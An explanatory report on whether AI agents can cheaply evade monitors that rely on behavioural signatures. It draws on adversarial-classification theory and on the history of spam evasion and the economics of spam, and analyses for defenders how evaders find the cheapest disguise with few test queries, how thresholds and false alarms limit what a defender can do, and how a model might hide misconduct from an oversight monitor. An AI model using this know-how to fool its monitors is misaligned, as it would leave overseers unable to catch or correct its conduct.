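# Can AI Agents Cheaply Evade Monitors That Rely on Behavioural Signatures?

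## Behavioural signatures and the monitors that read them

A behavioural signature is a regularity in how an AI agent acts that lets an observer recognise the agent, or its conduct, without being told. The rhythm of an agent's keystrokes can be a signature, as can the way it words a summary of a code change. Websites, software projects and AI developers have an interest in these signatures because asking agents to identify themselves works only when their operators cooperate.

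A ticket-selling website might block visitors that enter whole lines of text into its forms at once, because people type letter by letter. Suppose the operator of a blocked agent learns what the site looks for. This signature loses most of its value if the operator can change the behaviour in an afternoon and the agent can still buy tickets, but the site can keep using it if the change cripples the agent or leaves ten other telltale behaviours in place. AI companies face much the same question when they monitor their own models for misconduct, except that a model may be the one that learns the cues.

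### Agents, harnesses and monitors

An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a browser or a code editor. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes it as a model running in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a request to use a tool, and any tool output joins the conversation before the next step. The software that connects the model to its tools, called the harness, turns the model's decisions into clicks, keystrokes or commands.

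The harness matters because an outside observer only sees the model acting through it. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026), which trained classifiers to tell browsing agents apart, represents a visit to a website as a trace, τ = {(sₜ, uₜ, Δtₜ)}, where sₜ is what the agent saw at step t, uₜ is what it did, and Δtₜ is the time between consecutive actions. The model chooses the action, but the harness affects how the action looks from outside. Classifiers trained on one harness did little better than chance on another, so what looks like a model's habit is often produced by the model and harness together.

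A monitor is a person or program that watches an agent's activity to identify the agent or flag unwanted conduct. Its detector is the classifier that sorts the activity into classes. Pramod and colleagues split a monitor into three parts: a view (which part of the record it sees), a cadence (how often it looks) and a function that gives each moment a suspicion score, from 1 to 10 in their tests. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold. They also care about when the alarm comes, since one raised after the data has leaked is of little use.

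Monitors differ greatly in what they can observe. A website can observe what happens on its own pages, but not the user's instructions or the model's reasoning. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) used a script in the page to record typing, scrolling and mouse movement, and turned them into 50 behavioural features. It also collected 418 browser features, such as screen resolution and installed fonts. These describe the machine, so two quite different agents running on it can share them.

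The maintainers of a software project see even less of the process. They receive a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's code. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) uses the pull request's title and description, the commit messages (short notes attached to each saved change), the added lines of code, and 53 measurements such as the number of files changed and the hour of the day.

A company that runs the agent can see far more. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, reports that companies now commonly use a second language model as the monitor. This monitor reviews the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out on the way to an answer), or both, and works alongside ordinary security and network monitoring.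 *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) says that reading this reasoning offers a chance to catch the intent to misbehave, but that some misbehaviour will get past. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) adds activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal states. Because a probe's signal comes from inside the model, it is not a behavioural signature.

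AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and any other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Successful evasion reduces monitorability. According to the primer, many monitoring techniques are new, their limits are poorly understood, and some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. Taylor and colleagues report that in their tests many of the properties that monitoring depends on are already weakening, some faster than they had expected.

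### Signatures, markers, credentials and watermarks

Three other things can also tell an observer that an agent is at work, and it is easy to mistake them for signatures.

A declared marker is a label that an agent or its operator uses to disclose what the agent is, such as a name in a web request or a line in a commit message. All 458 pull requests from Anthropic's Claude Code in Ghaleb's dataset carried a line naming Claude as co-author. Anyone can delete such a line, so its absence proves very little. Before training the classifier, Ghaleb removed these lines, along with tool links and product names, which left the writing habits that formed the behavioural signature. The classifier lost only a little accuracy as a result.

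A cryptographic credential is harder to fake. The Internet Engineering Task Force draft *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) sets out a protocol by which agents sign their web requests with a cryptographic key. (Here "signature" means a mathematical proof of origin, not a pattern of behaviour.) A credential protects an honest agent against impostors but does not expose an agent that signs nothing. Wang and colleagues make this complaint about Web Bot Auth, a similar scheme, noting that it is voluntary and that malicious operators can stay out of it.

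A watermark is a pattern that a developer deliberately puts into a system's output so that someone who knows the pattern can find it later. Like a behavioural signature, it can be statistical and invisible to a casual reader. But a developer can design a watermark to survive tampering, whereas a signature is a by-product of how someone trained the model and built the harness, and nobody has tuned it to survive tampering. Ghaleb makes the same distinction, contrasting latent behaviour with a "self-applied watermark".

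### Recognising an agent and recognising misconduct

Monitors do two different jobs, and people often cite results from one as if they applied to the other.

A monitor's first job is to recognise who or what is acting. Wang and colleagues ask whether a visitor is a person or one of seven browsing agents, "regardless of intent". Lugoloobi and colleagues assume the visitor is an agent and ask which model drives it. Neither classifier shows whether the agent is doing something wrong.

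The second job is to recognise misconduct. A company watching its own agents generally knows which model is running. In the terms of AISI's primer, it needs to find out whether the system has made a mistake, attempted something unauthorised or pursued an unsanctioned strategy.

An agent that passes for a person on a shopping site has avoided identification, but the shop still has a record of its order. An agent can also be recognisable as Claude Code, for example, and still get a harmful change past its reviewers. There is also some reason to expect that certain cues will be harder to remove than others. An operator can change an agent's typing rhythm and still buy a ticket, but an agent that takes a customer database out of a company has to copy it at some point, however innocent the surrounding steps look.

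The two jobs sometimes overlap. If a website bans agents, for example, any agent using it is breaking the rules. Security researchers met a similar overlap long before language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson distinguishes signature detection, which looks for patterns of undesirable behaviour specified in advance, from anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual for a given user as suspect. Anomaly detection sometimes tries to tell two users apart instead of looking for intrusions directly, because a sudden change of habits may reveal a stolen account.

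### The person who disguises an agent and the model that disguises itself

Evasion means changing observable behaviour so that a detector misclassifies it, while still achieving the underlying aim. The evasion cost is the money, time, effort or task performance given up to make the change.

One possible evader is the operator, the person who runs the agent. Operators choose the model, write its instructions and can alter the harness. They can see whether a site blocks the agent and try something else if it does, even if the model has no information about the monitor. This situation is familiar in web security, where Wang and colleagues say bot detection remains an arms race.

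The other is the model. To evade a monitor deliberately, it would have to recognise that it may be under observation (researchers call this evaluation awareness), work out which cues matter, and control its behaviour well enough to change them, perhaps without ever learning whether the change worked. This would be difficult. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes one frontier AI agent monitoring another as typical, so the evading model may be about as capable as its monitor. A model could also evade a monitor without planning to. If developers rewarded it whenever the monitor raised no alarm, training could favour conduct that the monitor misses. OpenAI treats monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to hide as a separate problem.

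So evidence about what operators can do is weak evidence about what models can do. An operator can change an agent's timing in the harness, but the model itself may have no control over when its keystrokes are sent.

How well evasion works also depends on whether the defender has had a chance to respond. A fixed detector is one the defender has not updated since the behaviour changed, while a retrained detector has learned from examples of the altered behaviour. An evader who beats the fixed detector may do much worse against the retrained one.

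### What the accuracy figures mean when misconduct is rare

Suppose agents run 1,000,000 sessions, 100 of which are bad. A detector catches 90 of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent sessions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All sessions | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the detector catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Some researchers instead report the miss rate, which is the remaining 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the detector flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right. Even with these rates, it is only about 0.9% (90 out of 10,089), so a reviewer must check about 111 false alarms for every genuine one.

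F1 combines precision and recall into one score from 0 to 1, by the formula 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the example it is about 0.02. On a test set of 100 bad sessions and 100 innocent ones, the same detector raises 90 true alarms and one false one, and its F1 rises to 0.94. Because F1 changes with the share of bad sessions in the test set, Pramod and colleagues report recall at a fixed false-positive rate instead.

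With more than two classes, the per-class F1 scores can be averaged equally (macro F1) or in proportion to class size (weighted F1). Ghaleb reports a weighted F1 of 0.96 and a macro F1 of 0.84 for the same task, in which one agent, OpenAI's Codex, supplied nearly two thirds of the pull requests.

AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random true case above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on any one threshold or on how rare true cases are. The detector in the example must have an AUROC of at least 0.89, but 99 in 100 of its alarms are still false because true cases are so rare.

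Overlooking that rarity is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson calculated its effect for a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, with two intrusions that touch ten records each. Even if the detector missed nothing, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Cutting recall to 70% would lower that share only to 58%, because it depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but research on operators of power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most people would stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

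The precision of recent agent monitors also depends on how common misbehaviour is. *StepShield* (2026) reports a detector with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate. In a test set where 8.1% of the cases were bad, its precision was about 60%. If one session in 10,000 were bad, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 0.2%. It is hard to say which base rate is realistic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses 8%, but acknowledges that this is the rate of malicious requests from users, borrowed as the closest stand-in for misbehaviour by models.

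Identification is easier in this respect because agents are not rare. Wang and colleagues cite a figure from the internet company Cloudflare that AI bots made up 8.7% of HTML traffic in 2025. The figure includes crawlers as well as browsing agents, but at that rate about 90% of the example detector's alarms would be correct.

All this limits what a defender can do about evasion. Suppose evaders alter their behaviour and recall in the example falls from 90% to 50%. The defender can lower the threshold so that less suspicious sessions also raise an alarm. If this recovers the 40 lost cases but raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 3%, it adds about 20,000 false alarms, or 500 for each case recovered. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) warns that too many false alarms can overwhelm reviewers, and Pramod and colleagues accordingly tie the threshold to how much human review is available. A team that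 can review 200 false alarms per million sessions needs a false-positive rate of about 0.02%. Pramod and colleagues allow a rate of up to 10% in their own tests, which here would mean about 100,000 false alarms.

An evader can therefore look somewhat unusual as long as it scores below a threshold that the defender cannot practically lower.

The defender's best response is probably to add stages, as OpenAI does with its probes, reviewing model and investigative agent. If a second detector with the same error rates checked only the first one's alarms, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones would remain, making 45% of the remaining alarms correct. This assumes that the two detectors make mistakes independently. They probably don't, because both examine the same session, and a disguise that gets past the first may well get past the second.

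## What makes evasion cheap: the costs on each side

An evader only has to get below the detector's threshold, but doing so has a cost. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) assign costs to both the evader and the detector. They had spam filters in mind, but the same costs apply to any detector whose targets can change what they do.

### A game with prices

The game is between a defender, who trains a detector to separate malicious items from innocent ones, and an evader, who sends the malicious items and may alter them first. Each item x is a list of features, such as which words an email contains.

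The defender spends resources measuring each feature and incurs a penalty for each mistake. Measuring costs almost nothing in spam filtering, but in counter-terrorism it can take large staffs and expensive equipment. In the spam experiments, the penalty was 1 for missing a spam message and 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a genuine email.

The cost to the evader of changing x into x′ is W(x, x′), the sum of the costs of the individual changes. The evader gains ΔU, the difference between an item's value if it gets through and its value if the detector catches it. The evader looks for the lowest-cost x′ that the detector will pass and uses it only if W(x, x′) < ΔU. For example, a spammer has no reason to evade a filter if doing so requires deleting the sales pitch.

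So evasion is cheap when the cheapest change that is enough to evade the monitor costs less than ΔU. Whether a given expense is cheap therefore depends on how much there is to gain. A $1,000 disguise is cheap for someone stealing a customer database but too expensive for someone buying a concert ticket.

Suppose a spam message must lose 3 points of suspicion to get through, and success is worth 10 to the spammer. The spammer can change three features:

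| Feature | Suspicion shed | Cost of the change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 12 |

Changing A or B alone is not enough, but changing both lowers the detector's score by 3.5 points at a cost of 3, which leaves the spammer a profit of 7. Changing C would also work, but it costs 12, which is more than the message is worth. If the defender relies on C alone, the spammer therefore has no profitable way past the detector.

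The cost of evasion also depends on the threshold. If the defender lowers it by a point, the message must lose 4 points, A and B fall short, and the lowest-cost route is again C at 12. If the defender raises it by a point, changing A alone is enough, at a cost of 1. A defender who can't tolerate the extra false alarms from a lower threshold may therefore have to leave the low-cost route open.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 genuine emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer gained 20 points for getting a message past the filter and lost 1 point for each word added. With the lowest penalty for false alarms, an ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add words, and 408 when the spammer could only swap words for synonyms.

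They then built a filter that accounted for the spammer's best move. It missed 93 messages in the word-adding test and 164 in the synonym test, with no more than one false alarm in either. That is a large improvement, but the defender knew the spammer's costs, gains and method, and the spammer did not know that the filter had changed. When both sides kept adapting in the word-adding test, neither settled on a fixed strategy. Words that the spammer had overused began to look suspicious, so the spammer dropped them. Once those words looked innocent again, the spammer went back to them.

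Even without any evasion, the ordinary filter missed more spam when false alarms carried a heavier penalty. Raising the penalty for blocking a genuine email from 10 to 1,000 increased its misses from 94 to 165.

### What it costs to find the change

The spammer in this game knows how the filter works. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered that assumption unrealistic and dropped it. Their evader starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can then submit test messages to see whether the filter blocks them.

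They define the minimal adversarial cost of a detector c as

MAC(c, a) = min a(x), over all x that c passes as innocent,

where a(x) is what it costs the evader to use x instead of the message they would ideally send. In most of their work this cost is linear: a(x) = Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|, where xᵃ is the ideal message and aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. Later researchers named the search for a change close to this minimum, using few test queries, near-optimal evasion.

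Lowd and Meek proved two theorems about linear detectors, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, as many spam filters do. In both theorems the number of queries is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

- If the features are continuous, like the time between keystrokes, the evader can get as close to the minimal cost as they like (within a factor of 1 + ε, for any ε above zero).
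- If the features are yes-or-no, like the presence of a word, and every change costs the same, the evader can get within a factor of two.

The yes-or-no result is surprising because it is very hard to learn how such a detector works. Lowd and Meek also proved that determining whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does this quickly in every case, but the evader can find a good disguise without doing it.

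The continuous case has a lesson for defenders. The cheapest disguise there changes a single feature, the one with the most weight for its price. If a detector puts a lot of weight on a cue that is easy to change, that cue sets the price of evading the whole detector, however good the others are. (The spammer in the worked example needed two features only because there was a limit to how much suspicion each could shed.)

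Lowd and Meek tested the yes-or-no case on two spam filters, a naive Bayes filter (the standard choice at the time) and a maximum entropy filter. They trained both on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled. The simulated spammer could add or disguise words from a list.

| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 English words | 23 | 261,000 |
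| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 English words | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 |

The spammer's disguises came within 17% of the minimum number of word changes in the median case and within 50% in the worst case. Using the short word list cut the number of test messages by about nine tenths but added a few words to each disguise, so an evader can send fewer test messages if it accepts more word changes. The maximum entropy filter took fewer changes to evade, which Lowd and Meek attribute to it giving large weights to more words.

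These medians leave out the runs in which the search never started, 16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy. But the filters were also stricter than most people would tolerate, blocking 10% of genuine mail (though some of that was probably mislabelled), and a more lenient filter would presumably be easier to evade. The larger weakness is that nobody updated the filter while it received hundreds of thousands of test messages. Lowd and Meek leave open whether what an attacker learns about one version of a filter would help against a later one.

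*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory beyond linear detectors. If every possible item is a point in space, a detector divides that space into a suspicious region and an innocent one. The paper's results cover any detector for which one of the two regions is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. This includes many anomaly detectors, such as one that flags everything outside a sphere around normal behaviour.

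They showed that when costs add up feature by feature, the evader can again get close to the minimum cost with a polynomial number of queries. Mapping such a detector's whole boundary can take exponentially many queries, but the evader needs only one low-cost point that the detector doesn't flag. However, if the evader's cost is instead straight-line distance and the suspicious region is the convex one, no efficient method can guarantee a disguise within any fixed factor of the minimum cost.

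A polynomial number of queries can still be large. In a companion paper, *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues report that the best method then known for a convex innocent region needed on the order of D⁵ queries, where D is the number of features. For the 50 behavioural features that Wang and colleagues recorded from browsing agents, D⁵ is more than 300 million. This is an upper limit, and a lucky or well-informed evader could need far fewer. But a website would probably notice long before an evader made that many visits. Nelson and colleagues also count queries against the evader, because they use up resources and arouse suspicion.

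Defenders probably can't build a detector that is easy to train but hard to reverse-engineer. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, cite their earlier proof that if a defender can learn a detector in polynomial time, an evader can reverse-engineer it in polynomial time too. In practice, defenders have to rely on limiting how many attempts an evader gets and how much each attempt reveals.

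### Which cues to rely on

In the worked example, the defender did better by relying on one feature instead of three. This seems to conflict with an earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014), which found that using few features can help the evader.

Engineers usually prune features to stop a detector from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Li and Vorobeychik selected between 5 and 1,000 of 3,000 features in a collection of Enron emails, trained four kinds of classifier, and let a simulated spammer respond. Minimizing errors generally took more features with the spammer than without. When a large share of the mail was malicious, evasion could account for most of the remaining errors.

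The two results are compatible, because Li and Vorobeychik kept the features that best separated spam from genuine mail in the training data, regardless of how hard they were to change. A short list chosen that way may contain only features like A and B, whereas the defender in the worked example chose C because it was hard to change. A defender who relies on C alone also loses whatever A and B reveal about spammers who don't try to hide, which the example does not show.

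C may also be less costly than it looks. Li and Vorobeychik's main point is that evaders can often replace one feature with another that does the same job, as when a spammer writes "cash" for "money". If the spammer in the example found a substitute for C at a cost of 3, a detector built on C alone would cost no more to evade than the original. In their simulations, allowing substitutes lowered the evader's costs considerably, and more so when each feature had more substitutes. They note that Unix commands have the same problem, since several of them can copy a file. This matters for AI agents, many of which work by issuing such commands. Li and Vorobeychik's simplest remedy is to treat interchangeable features as one, so that the detector records that a file was copied but not which command copied it.

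Nelson and colleagues allow for features that an evader cannot change without making the attack worthless. An agent stealing a database, for example, has to copy the data out. If a detector could recognise that copying in any form, the agent could not evade it without giving up the theft.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) works out how a defender should choose cues when everybody knows the rule. In its game, the defender publishes a classifier, and the people it judges, who need not be criminals, then change whatever is worth changing. For example, if a school learned that children from homes with many books do well and used the number of books to decide admissions, parents could buy books that nobody reads. Similarly, a harmless shopping agent that a website blocks has as much reason to pass for a person as a harmful agent does.

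Their main result is for what they call separable costs, which have the form c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. Roughly, each state has a price, and moving from x to y costs the difference. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs the price of 50 books. For these costs, they give an efficient method that gets as close as the defender wants to the best possible accuracy. The resulting classifier scores people only on what is expensive to change, and raises its threshold to allow for how much they would pay. For general cost functions, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard.

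The test used 7,076 reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The spammer's cost was mainly lost revenue. A spammer can easily delete a web link or phone number, but the review then earns less, so the cost of deleting one was set at 1. Adding words loses the spammer almost nothing, so the cost of adding one was set at 0.1. The method beat a standard classifier even when spammers altered their reviews only slightly, and even when the defender had the costs somewhat wrong.

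That last finding is reassuring but not guaranteed to hold. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) proves that any error in the assumed costs can be ruinous in the worst case, because for any two different sets of costs there is some population on which a detector that is perfect under one set does no better than guessing under the other. The proof constructs that population to be as difficult as possible, so a detector would usually do better on a real one. Still, a defender who gets only one try should prepare for a range of plausible costs instead of trusting a single estimate.

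Defenders can also try to raise the other side's costs. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) includes a version of the game in which the defender pays to make changes more expensive for the other side. Costs may also shift in response to the detector itself. In *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026) give the example of American colleges that made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. In their simulations, a decision-maker who planned for such shifts gave up some accuracy in the first round but lost less overall, partly because the chosen rule made later gaming harder. Similarly, if many websites blocked agents based on typing rhythm, someone would have a reason to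 sell software that imitates human typing, and the price of that disguise could drop.

### Paying once and paying every time

W(x, x′) is a single number, but it can stand for quite different expenses. Some fall on the evader only once.

Smartcard testers have long made this distinction. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) assigns an attack one set of points for "identification", the effort of creating it and showing that it works, and another for "exploitation", the effort of then carrying it out. The points reflect factors such as time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the device, and the total measures how capable an attacker would have to be. The general security-evaluation method from which the smartcard rules derive combines the two phases, according to slides from the industry body GlobalPlatform (2026).

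For an evader of behavioural detectors, three costs are worth separating:

- the cost of the first evasion, F, which covers finding out what works;
- the cost of each repetition, r, such as the effort of altering one more message;
- lost task performance, l, such as a sale that the altered message fails to make or the extra minutes that a slowed-down agent takes.

Evasion is profitable over n uses if F/n + r + l < ΔU. In the worked example, the changes to A and B cost 3 per message and leave a surplus of 7. If discovering those changes cost 7,000, the spammer would break even after 1,000 messages. If the defender retrained the detector after 500 messages and the changes stopped working, the spammer would lose 3,500 overall.

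This is why a quarter of a million test messages needn't deter a spammer. Lowd and Meek's evader with the short word list needed about 25,000 against naive Bayes, which is one test for every 40 messages in a campaign of a million. Someone running thousands of ticket-buying agents can spread the effort of testing across them in the same way. A model that intends to misbehave only once can't, and it may not get any test runs either. But the person who bears F need not be the person who benefits. If one operator works out a disguise and builds it into a widely used harness, everyone else who uses the harness bears little more than r + l.

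The defender has fixed and recurring costs too.

| | Evader | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Before it works at all | First evasion: test queries, time, expertise | Data: collecting and labelling examples |
| When the other side adapts | Finding a new disguise | Retraining, with fresh labelled data |
| Every time | Altering each message or session | Measuring each session |
| Damage to one's own purpose | Lost task performance | False alarms: innocent users blocked, reviewers' time |

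Labelling can be the largest item in the data budget, since a person may have to work out each example's true label. Evasion makes this harder because, as *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) points out, the defender sees people's features only after they have altered them.

Each round of retraining needs more such data. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) describes a typical update, in which the defender adds an altered copy of every training example to the original set and trains on both. This doubles the data in each cycle, even though a formula supplies the altered copies. A defender in the field has a harder task, because they must first catch some disguised cases. Li and Vorobeychik call repeated retraining a weak answer because evaders adapt quickly and labelling is slow and expensive.

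Retraining has one advantage over the evader's search, though: a single update works against everyone who uses the same disguise. A lower threshold, by contrast, adds false alarms with each new batch of sessions. So the defender can be better off retraining often than lowering the threshold, provided that each update forces evaders to search again. Experiments on retrained detectors are needed to test whether it does.

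### What the models leave out

These models use invented values for costs and gains. Dalvi and colleagues chose a gain of 20 and a cost of 1 per word, and Hardt and colleagues describe their own coefficients as "rather arbitrary". The experiments show what would follow if such values were right. Establishing that evaders lose little in practice would require measuring what spammers, malware authors and agent operators actually give up.

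The models also imply, oddly, that punishment can encourage evasion. ΔU is the payoff for getting through minus the payoff for getting caught, so a fine increases it. If the spammer in the worked example faced a fine of 5, ΔU would rise from 10 to 15, and changing C at a cost of 12 would become worthwhile. This happens because the spammer in the model always sends something. A real spammer, or the operator of an agent, could decide that the business was no longer worth it.

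Lowd and Meek assume that the evader learns the verdict on every test message. This is easy with email, because anyone can open an account and see which messages arrive. A monitor that logs what it flags but blocks nothing gives the evader much less information. Nelson and colleagues list noisy or partly hidden verdicts among the obstacles for a real evader. They also suggest that a detector with some randomness in its verdicts may be harder to evade, but say that nobody has proved this.

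Another obstacle is that evaders can't edit features directly. They edit emails or the timing of keystrokes, and the detector computes the features from those. One edit can shift several features at once, some in the wrong direction, and some combinations of feature values are impossible to produce. Dalvi and colleagues treat the effort of changing each feature as separate and add these efforts up, which can make a disguise look easier or harder than it is.

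Finally, in most of these models the evader always disguises an item when the cost is even slightly below the gain, and never when it is slightly above. People are less consistent, and *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) is one attempt at a more realistic model. For an AI model acting on its own, whether it can control the behaviour in question may matter more than the cost of changing it. A model that can control the behaviour may need only a little extra computation to change it, while one that can't will be unable to change it however large the gain.

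## Spam and malware: what changing the cue has cost

For decades, spammers and malware authors have been changing the cues that give them away. Researchers have seen inside a few of their businesses, so the history of both fields includes some of the real prices missing from the cost models.

### How word filters decayed

Early spam was easy to recognise. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, recalls subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which the basic filters in email programs could match word for word. When filters began to scan message bodies too, spammers put stray punctuation or meaningless formatting code inside the telltale words, which people could still read but simple filters no longer matched. Later filters weighed all the words in a message statistically, so spammers padded their messages with ordinary English.

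These changes took little effort because software could apply them to every message, but they also created new cues. Some filters removed the stray punctuation and fake code, checked the words underneath, and counted the disguise as further evidence of spam. Legitimate senders rarely put code in the middle of a word, so the disguise could be stronger evidence of spam than the word it hid.

Spam filters would have become less accurate even if no spammer had tried to evade them. Fawcett went through one recipient's spam from 2002 week by week, looking for words that suddenly became more frequent. "Free" and "click" came and went all year. But "nigeria" and "lagos" surged in a single week, during a wave of messages asking for help to move money out of a Nigerian bank account. Before that scam, "nigeria" had not been a strong sign of spam. So a fall in a detector's accuracy is not in itself evidence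 of evasion. The same is true of detectors of AI agents, since companies update their models and harnesses for many reasons unrelated to detection.

Filters also began to use the internet address a message came from. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) describe in *Spamalytics* how spammers and defenders adapted to each other. Shared blacklists of addresses drove spammers to send their mail through botnets, networks of infected computers belonging to other people. Filters that read the content drove them to build software that made every message different. Kanich and colleagues think these defences changed how spammers worked but did little to reduce the spam problem.

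Blacklisting was fast. Kanich and colleagues followed 40,864 infected computers in a botnet called Storm, and 81% of them appeared on one widely used blacklist. Most of those were already listed when the researchers first saw them receive orders to send spam. For the others, the median delay was an hour and a half. But Storm's operators could replace the computers by sending emails that tricked people into installing the Storm software. Kanich and colleagues estimate that the operators could recruit between 3,500 and 8,500 new machines a day this way.

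### What a spam message earned

Kanich and colleagues got their figures by infiltrating Storm. They ran eight of the machines that passed orders from the operators to the infected computers, and rewrote the orders so that links in the spam led to harmless copies of the advertised websites. They tracked one campaign for an online pharmacy over 26 days in 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of addresses targeted |
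|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 orders would have totalled $2,731.88, or a little under $8 per million messages. The pharmacy probably kept about half, leaving the spammer about $4 per million. The average message was worth less than a thousandth of a cent to its sender, yet Storm's operators still found it worthwhile to make each one different. So r, the cost of each repetition in the earlier formula, must have been close to zero.

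The first evasion cost more, but not much more. Kanich and colleagues guess that developing and maintaining the botnet's software cost about as much as two or three good programmers, and that work included far more than disguising messages. They controlled only about 1.5% of the botnet, and scaled up their results to estimate that the whole pharmacy campaign would have brought in about $3.5 million a year if it had run continuously. This is a large extrapolation from 28 sales. They call it speculative and warn strongly against using their response rates to justify assumptions about other campaigns.

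The business also had less room for extra costs than its revenue suggests. Hiring someone to send spam cost a little under $80 per million messages. At that price, sending the recorded part of the campaign would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times what it would have earned. Kanich and colleagues conclude that Storm's operators were probably advertising for themselves, and that spammers with such thin margins might be vulnerable to new defences.

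Altering every message mostly failed against the best filters. The researchers added their own test accounts to Storm's mailing lists to see which messages arrived. About one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter in the researchers' own department, on slightly lenient settings, let through about one in 760. These figures come from a single campaign, but they suggest that spam survived because it cost so little to send rather than because the disguises were good. Many smaller email domains also seemed to have no effective filtering.

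The cost to everyone else was much larger. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. The ratio is about 100 to 1, and it would be higher if the cost estimate were also worldwide.

The $20 billion is the cost of spam in general, and the $200 million is spammers' revenue rather than their spending on evasion, so these figures don't show that detecting spam cost 100 times as much as evading detection. But revenue does set a rough ceiling on spending, because spammers as a group can't go on spending more than they earn. If Rao and Reiley are right, spammers worldwide spent no more than about $200 million a year on everything, including disguises and botnets. Evaders who have little money and fail almost every time can therefore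 still impose very large costs on others.

### Payment was harder to replace

Spammers could cheaply replace most of what they needed. Around 2011, criminals could buy control of infected computers for between half a cent and 20 cents each, depending on the country, and domain names cost less than a dollar each in bulk. But customers paid by card, so the seller also needed a bank willing to process payments for counterfeit watches or unlicensed drugs.

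Few banks were willing to handle payments for spammers. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) describes how researchers bought goods advertised in spam and traced the payments. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St. Kitts & Nevis, handled the payments for 95% of the spam that advertised products. Spammers rarely switched banks because opening a new account to accept cards took days or weeks, and payment companies often held back part of the takings as security.

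Virus Bulletin warned that closing the three banks would not necessarily end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. Complaints to the card networks by makers of branded drugs and software soon provided a test. The makers had undercover buyers place orders, then identified the account that received each payment and reported it. Nearly all of the accounts they complained about fell out of use within a month. The table shows what happened the next time someone tried to buy from the same seller, and compares these cases with accounts that fell out of use without a complaint.

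| Next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Processed at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Processed at a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

So complaints usually forced sellers to change banks and seldom put them out of business. But a seller that left a bank could forfeit the money held there, sometimes more than $1 million. The complaints did more damage to sellers of pirated software, whom the brand owners pursued one after another. Six of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints led to no further successful purchase, compared with 8 of the 44 that drew none. These numbers are small, but one software seller told its partners that it was closing until it could find another bank.

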